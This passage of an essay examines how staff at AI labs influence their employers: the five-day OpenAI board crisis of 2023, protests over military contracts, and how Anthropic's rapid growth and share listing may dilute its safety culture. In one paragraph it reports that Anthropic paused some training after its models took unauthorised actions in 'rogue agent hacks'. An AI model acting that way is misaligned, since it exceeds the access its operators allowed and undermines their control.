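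Dissent had more effect at OpenAI in March 2026, when some employees openly criticised the company's newly announced agreement with the Pentagon. Within days OpenAI added explicit limits on the surveillance of Americans, and Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Customers were complaining too, so staff criticism was not the only pressure on the company. Publicity also helped end OpenAI's exit agreements, which the company abandoned only after a journalist had published them. Employees also resigned or threatened to resign at Google in 2018 and at OpenAI in 2023, when a staff letter helped to bring Altman back. Voice seems to work better when it is public or when resignations may follow, as Hirschman would have expected.

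One of the labs' biggest concessions in 2026 was Anthropic's decision to pause some training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traces the pause to incidents in which the company's models had taken unauthorised actions. Staff who had been warning of such behaviour may have found it easier to get a hearing afterwards. The July staff letter came before both chief executives called for pacing, but neither has said that it persuaded him.

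The postponement of Anthropic's next pretraining run is the most interesting case because some staff had been asking for almost exactly that. Amodei announced it on 30 November, six days after Mills's article, but the company must have decided on it earlier, because its spokesperson had already mentioned a pretraining delay, apparently the same one, in the article. The internal argument could have contributed to that decision. Amodei said the delay was for securing the weights and improving alignment, which are reasons that worried employees would have given him, but he could also have reached them alone. The postponement was also for six weeks, much less than the people who wanted to stop training had asked for.

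## Whether staff unity comes from the mission or from money

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign unless the company took back Sam Altman, whom its board had just dismissed, and within two days he was back. This is the biggest concession staff at an AI lab have ever won, and it had nothing to do with slowing AI development. A lab can't run if most of its researchers leave, so a united staff can overrule its board. How they use that power depends on what unites them. OpenAI's employees shared a mission, a leader and a financial interest in the company.

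### Five days at OpenAI

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and its six directors owed their duty to humanity, not to investors. They were Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

- Friday, 17 November. Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that day, as did Jakub Pachocki and two other senior researchers.
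- Saturday, 18 November. Investors pressed the board to reverse its decision. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that neither malfeasance nor the company's safety practices had caused it.
- Sunday, 19 November. Altman came to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Around midnight Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team.
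- Monday, 20 November. Staff published a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. About 500 of some 770 employees had signed by the morning and more than 700 by the evening. Sutskever signed too, and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.
- Tuesday, 21 November. Late that night OpenAI announced Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

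Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value that spring. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

### Mission, Altman or equity

The letter appealed to the mission, accusing the directors of undermining it and complaining that they had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever confirmed that Toner had said something like this. Her position was defensible, since OpenAI had promised in its Charter to give way to a careful rival. But staff who thought the world was safer with OpenAI in the lead would have seen it as a betrayal.

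Microsoft was an odd destination for people who cared mainly about the mission. It has ordinary shareholders, and no nonprofit board would have controlled what the team built there. The threat to move there may have been partly a bluff. That December, Business Insider reported that few of the staff had wanted to go.

Personal loyalty to Altman doesn't explain all of the signatures either. Many employees liked him, but Sutskever and Murati also signed the letter. Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and that much of the material came from Murati. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that staff were scared to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. She had voted to fire him and has an interest in defending that decision, but if she is right, some people signed out of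 fear.

The share sale gave many employees a good reason to sign, although Microsoft offered to match their pay. But OpenAI had only about 375 employees in January 2023, so roughly half of the staff had joined that year, and probably few of them could sell shares yet. Some may still have worried about what their shares would be worth later.

We can't infer from the number of signatures whether staff were loyal to the mission, to Altman or to their equity, because any of these would have produced a letter with hundreds of signatures. Toner said some people were about to make a lot of money, while others loved their team, feared for their jobs or cared about the work. All of them had a reason to want OpenAI to survive, and that Monday Altman's return looked like the only way to save it.

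People's later actions are better evidence of how loyal they were to Altman. Sutskever, Murati and Jan Leike had all left by the following autumn. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the staff working on AGI safety had gone. Many people seem to have supported Altman's return to save the company and later lost confidence in its direction.

### Why the board lost

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his successor. Microsoft already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, so a team that moved there could have continued its work.

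Microsoft's offer also made it easier for employees to act together. Suppose an employee values her job at an intact OpenAI at 10, a job at Microsoft at 6, and a job at an OpenAI that everyone else has left at 0 (these numbers are invented). If *q* is the probability that most of her colleagues leave, staying is worth 10(1 − *q*), so she will leave if *q* is above 40 per cent. Without Microsoft's offer, leaving might be worth only 3 to her, and she would leave only if *q* were above 70 per cent. She would prefer that everyone stayed, but once 500 colleagues have signed, she can hardly count on that, and she may leave even if she has no objection to the board's decision.

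The directors made things worse by explaining so little. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. Employees devoted to the mission might have hesitated to back Altman if they had heard this in November 2023. The directors may have had legal reasons for keeping quiet, but as a result staff had to choose between a leader they knew and a decision the board would not justify.

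Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, and admitted that he had relied heavily on secondhand information. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI's new board found that the old directors had lost trust in Altman, but that worries about safety or the pace of development had not caused his dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. In May 2026, the jury in Musk's case found that he had sued too late, so its verdict didn't settle who had been right in 2023.

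Anthropic has a comparable safeguard in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint and remove directors. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an opinion column, doubts how far the trust will constrain the seven founders, who keep 50.1 per cent of the votes. Staff could be just as hard to overrule. If the trust's directors dismissed a popular founder, or stopped a training run that most employees believed in, they could face the same threat as OpenAI's board. Their position would be much stronger if most staff also wanted the run stopped.

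### When staff asked for less revenue

Employees have sometimes used their influence to make their employer give up money. The best-known case is the 2018 protest at Google against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage. Google's managers told staff the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaked emails showed its sales team hoped for up to $250 million a year. Even that would have been less than 0.2 per cent of the parent company's 2018 revenue.

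In late February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, more than 300 employees of Google and over 60 of OpenAI signed an open letter asking their own leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands, as Anthropic had. They were supporting a competitor and asking their employers to risk losing a customer, which is difficult to explain by loyalty to a chief executive or concern for the share price.

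| Case | Share of staff who signed | What they wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | More than 90% | Altman reinstated and the board gone | Altman returned and most of the directors left |
| Google, 2018 | About 5% | No part in Project Maven | Google let the contract lapse |
| Google, February 2026 | Less than 1% | Limits on military use | No public commitment to the letter's demands |
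| OpenAI, February 2026 | Between 1% and 2% | Limits on military use | OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, then added limits |

The protest against Maven succeeded although only a small minority of Google's staff joined it, so staff don't need unanimity or a common belief about AGI to influence their employer. But they do seem to need a demand that the employer can meet without losing much. In 2024, Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a $1.2 billion contract with Israel.

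No lab's staff has ever threatened to quit en masse to demand restraint. Even the 1,000 or so people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 didn't threaten to quit. Employees might find it harder to unite behind a pause than behind Altman's return, because a pause would put many people's belief in the goal in conflict with their belief in the strategy and their financial interests. In 2023, most of these motives favored bringing Altman back.

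### Anthropic's growth and its employees' wealth

When Vendrov joined Anthropic in late 2022, about forty people worked in its office, and even then not all of them had come for the mission. At lunch, somebody said that they were all there because they worried about AI destroying humanity. A colleague answered that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, they changed the subject.

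Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026). Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) gives about 2,300 for the end of 2025. So at least 82 per cent of its September 2026 staff had joined since the start of 2025.

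Accounts differ on what this has done to the culture. Nolan's sources said that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. The Washington Post, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), found a tight-knit company where people treat several beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably supersede humans and that the United States must limit China's AI. Both accounts could be right, since staff can agree about the future of AI and still become less careful in their daily work.

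Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. It ended the day worth $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). The average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the offer price, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026). This average is a poor guide to a typical employee's stake because a few people own so much. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that about 5,100 employees held more than $1 million each, including nearly 600 with more than $100 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that there were only about 2,800 millionaires, including former staff, but it counted only vested shares. Reuters could not verify either estimate.

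The listing makes it harder to tell why people stay. In 2025 Amodei refused to match the huge salaries Meta was offering. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* quotes him as saying that Meta was trying to buy "something that cannot be bought", namely alignment with the mission. Meta seems to have taken the mission seriously too. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Cult of Safety* reports that Meta tried to win over Anthropic's staff by promising to move away from freely available models, which many of those staff considered dangerous.

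But people who turned Meta down also made an excellent investment. In May 2025, The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that Anthropic was buying shares from long-serving staff at a company valuation of $61.5 billion. Eighteen months later the company was worth about 28 times as much, though each share gained less because Anthropic had issued new ones. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, attributed the low turnover to what people would give up if they left. The estimates of employees' wealth come from Hill, but Benson's explanation fits the figures at least as well as Amodei's.

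For some employees, money and mission are hard to separate because they plan to give much of the money away. A recruiter asked Vendrov to pledge two-thirds of his equity and told him all the founders had. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company will add three times as much. Suppose an early employee pledges $5 million in shares and the company adds $15 million. If a pause then halves the share price before the charity sells, the charity loses $10 million. If the charity works on AI safety, a sincere altruist could oppose a pause for that reason alone.

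Owning shares also affects what employees argue for, even when it doesn't affect whether they leave. If the share price falls by 10 per cent, an employee with $40 million in vested shares loses $4 million whether she stays or goes. So the fall gives her no reason to resign, but she does have a reason to object when somebody suggests a delay that could lower the price. This reason is stronger at a listed company, where she sees the price every day.

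### What Amodei reportedly said about new hires

In August 2026 several outlets reported that Amodei distrusted his newer employees. The claim originated in an Axios article of 3 August, which cited one source familiar with the matter. Later that month, *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026) repeated that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons, also citing a single unnamed source.

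The story became harsher as others retold it. Landymore's (2026) sarcastic summary of the Axios report for Futurism, *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, attributed to Amodei only the worry that new hires were coming for the money. The word "rats" apparently came from the headline, and there is no good evidence that Amodei said it. But IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Just Called His Employees 'A Bunch of Rats'* then presented it as something he had said about people who left.

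The milder claim is plausible. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed to go public, so anyone who applied that summer had reason to expect valuable shares. Its interviews also suggest that it worried about applicants' motives. One applicant told Mills that the interviewer had asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Two former employees said the question wasn't part of the interview in their time, though other candidates recalled it from 2025.

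The question addresses the conflict that matters most, but candidates can guess the right answer, and some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. A poster on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, said they had told their interviewer they wouldn't be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like this. If interviewers mark people down for such answers, they may reject honest candidates and hire ones who have rehearsed. An equity pledge like Vendrov's is a better test because it costs the candidate something.

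### Harrison and Carroll's simulation of growth

J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll modelled how a firm keeps or loses its culture in *Keeping the Faith* (1991). Each simulated employee has a score for how well they fit the culture management wants. Recruits arrive with different scores, which are higher on average if the firm is selective. Managers and colleagues then socialise them, and people who fit badly are more likely to leave.

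A simplified version with invented numbers shows how hiring, socialisation and turnover interact. Scores run from 0 to 1.

1. A firm with an average score of 0.9 doubles its staff by hiring people who average 0.5. The average falls to 0.7.
2. During the year, socialisation closes a fifth of the gap between each person's score and 1. The average rises to 0.76.
3. If the firm doubles every year, its average eventually settles at about 0.67. If it grows by only 10 per cent a year, it settles at about 0.87.
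4. Turnover can push the average either way. Suppose a firm of 100 people has an average of 0.6, and ten of them leave and make way for recruits who average 0.5. If the leavers' average was 0.2, the firm's average rises to 0.63. If they were typical employees, it falls to 0.59.

A culture can therefore stay strong despite high turnover or weaken despite low turnover. Harrison and Carroll's later book, *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, concludes that people joining and leaving, and the organisation's growth, play a central part in shaping its culture, which studies of socialisation alone would miss.

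The table applies the first two steps to Anthropic's headcounts. It assumes that the average score was 0.9 at the end of 2024, that nobody left, and that employees went through one round of socialisation after each year's hiring in 2025 and 2026.

| Recruits' average score | Company average if socialisation closes 20% of the gap | Company average if it closes 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
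| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

So a company can grow more than fivefold in under two years and keep most of its culture if it chooses recruits carefully and socialises them intensively. Anthropic tries to do both, through culture interviews and Amodei's talks twice a month. Nobody outside the company knows which cell of the table is most accurate. Someone who believes in the mission could also get the same score as someone who has only learned to talk as if she did.

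### Less restrained or less doctrinaire

A single score also hides what the company is asking recruits to accept. Someone who joins Anthropic for the money can easily agree that the company must stay at the frontier, since that should also raise the value of her shares. She has less reason to accept that it should hold back a product or stop a training run. Growth could therefore weaken staff support for restraint, while very few employees question the strategy of staying at the frontier.

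Reports about Anthropic fit this pattern, though they are few and mostly anonymous. Nolan's sources described a strain on the safety culture. In a column carried by NDTV, former employees said the company's view on existential risk was hard to contradict. Some of these people may be describing different years.

Dilution may also have benefits. An engineer who came for the pay has staked less of her self-respect on the belief that Anthropic makes the world safer, so she may find it easier to admit that an evaluation was sloppy. March's simulation suggests that an organisation learns more when newcomers disagree with it, and a company of 5,300 can hire people from aviation or nuclear power who have never thought much about AGI. But these benefits depend on hiring people with different knowledge and beliefs, and a thousand recruits who all want the share price to rise add little variety.

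New employees aren't always less committed to the mission. Jacob Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months when he resigned in protest and gave up his unvested shares. Growth hasn't stopped the company from holding back, either. It was larger than ever when it limited access to Mythos and postponed its next pretraining run. But its leaders made those decisions, and the founders' votes protect them from impatient shareholders. Staff growth would matter more if the leaders wanted to slow down much further and employees resisted, or if the leaders wanted to speed up and employees had to stop them.

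The listing might make the second kind of resistance easier, because an employee who has already sold shares worth several million dollars can afford to lose her job. Khaleej Times reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day and can sell up to another 35 per cent after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. Staff who have kept quiet to protect their shares will then have less to lose by speaking, and those who stayed only for the shares will have less reason to stay.
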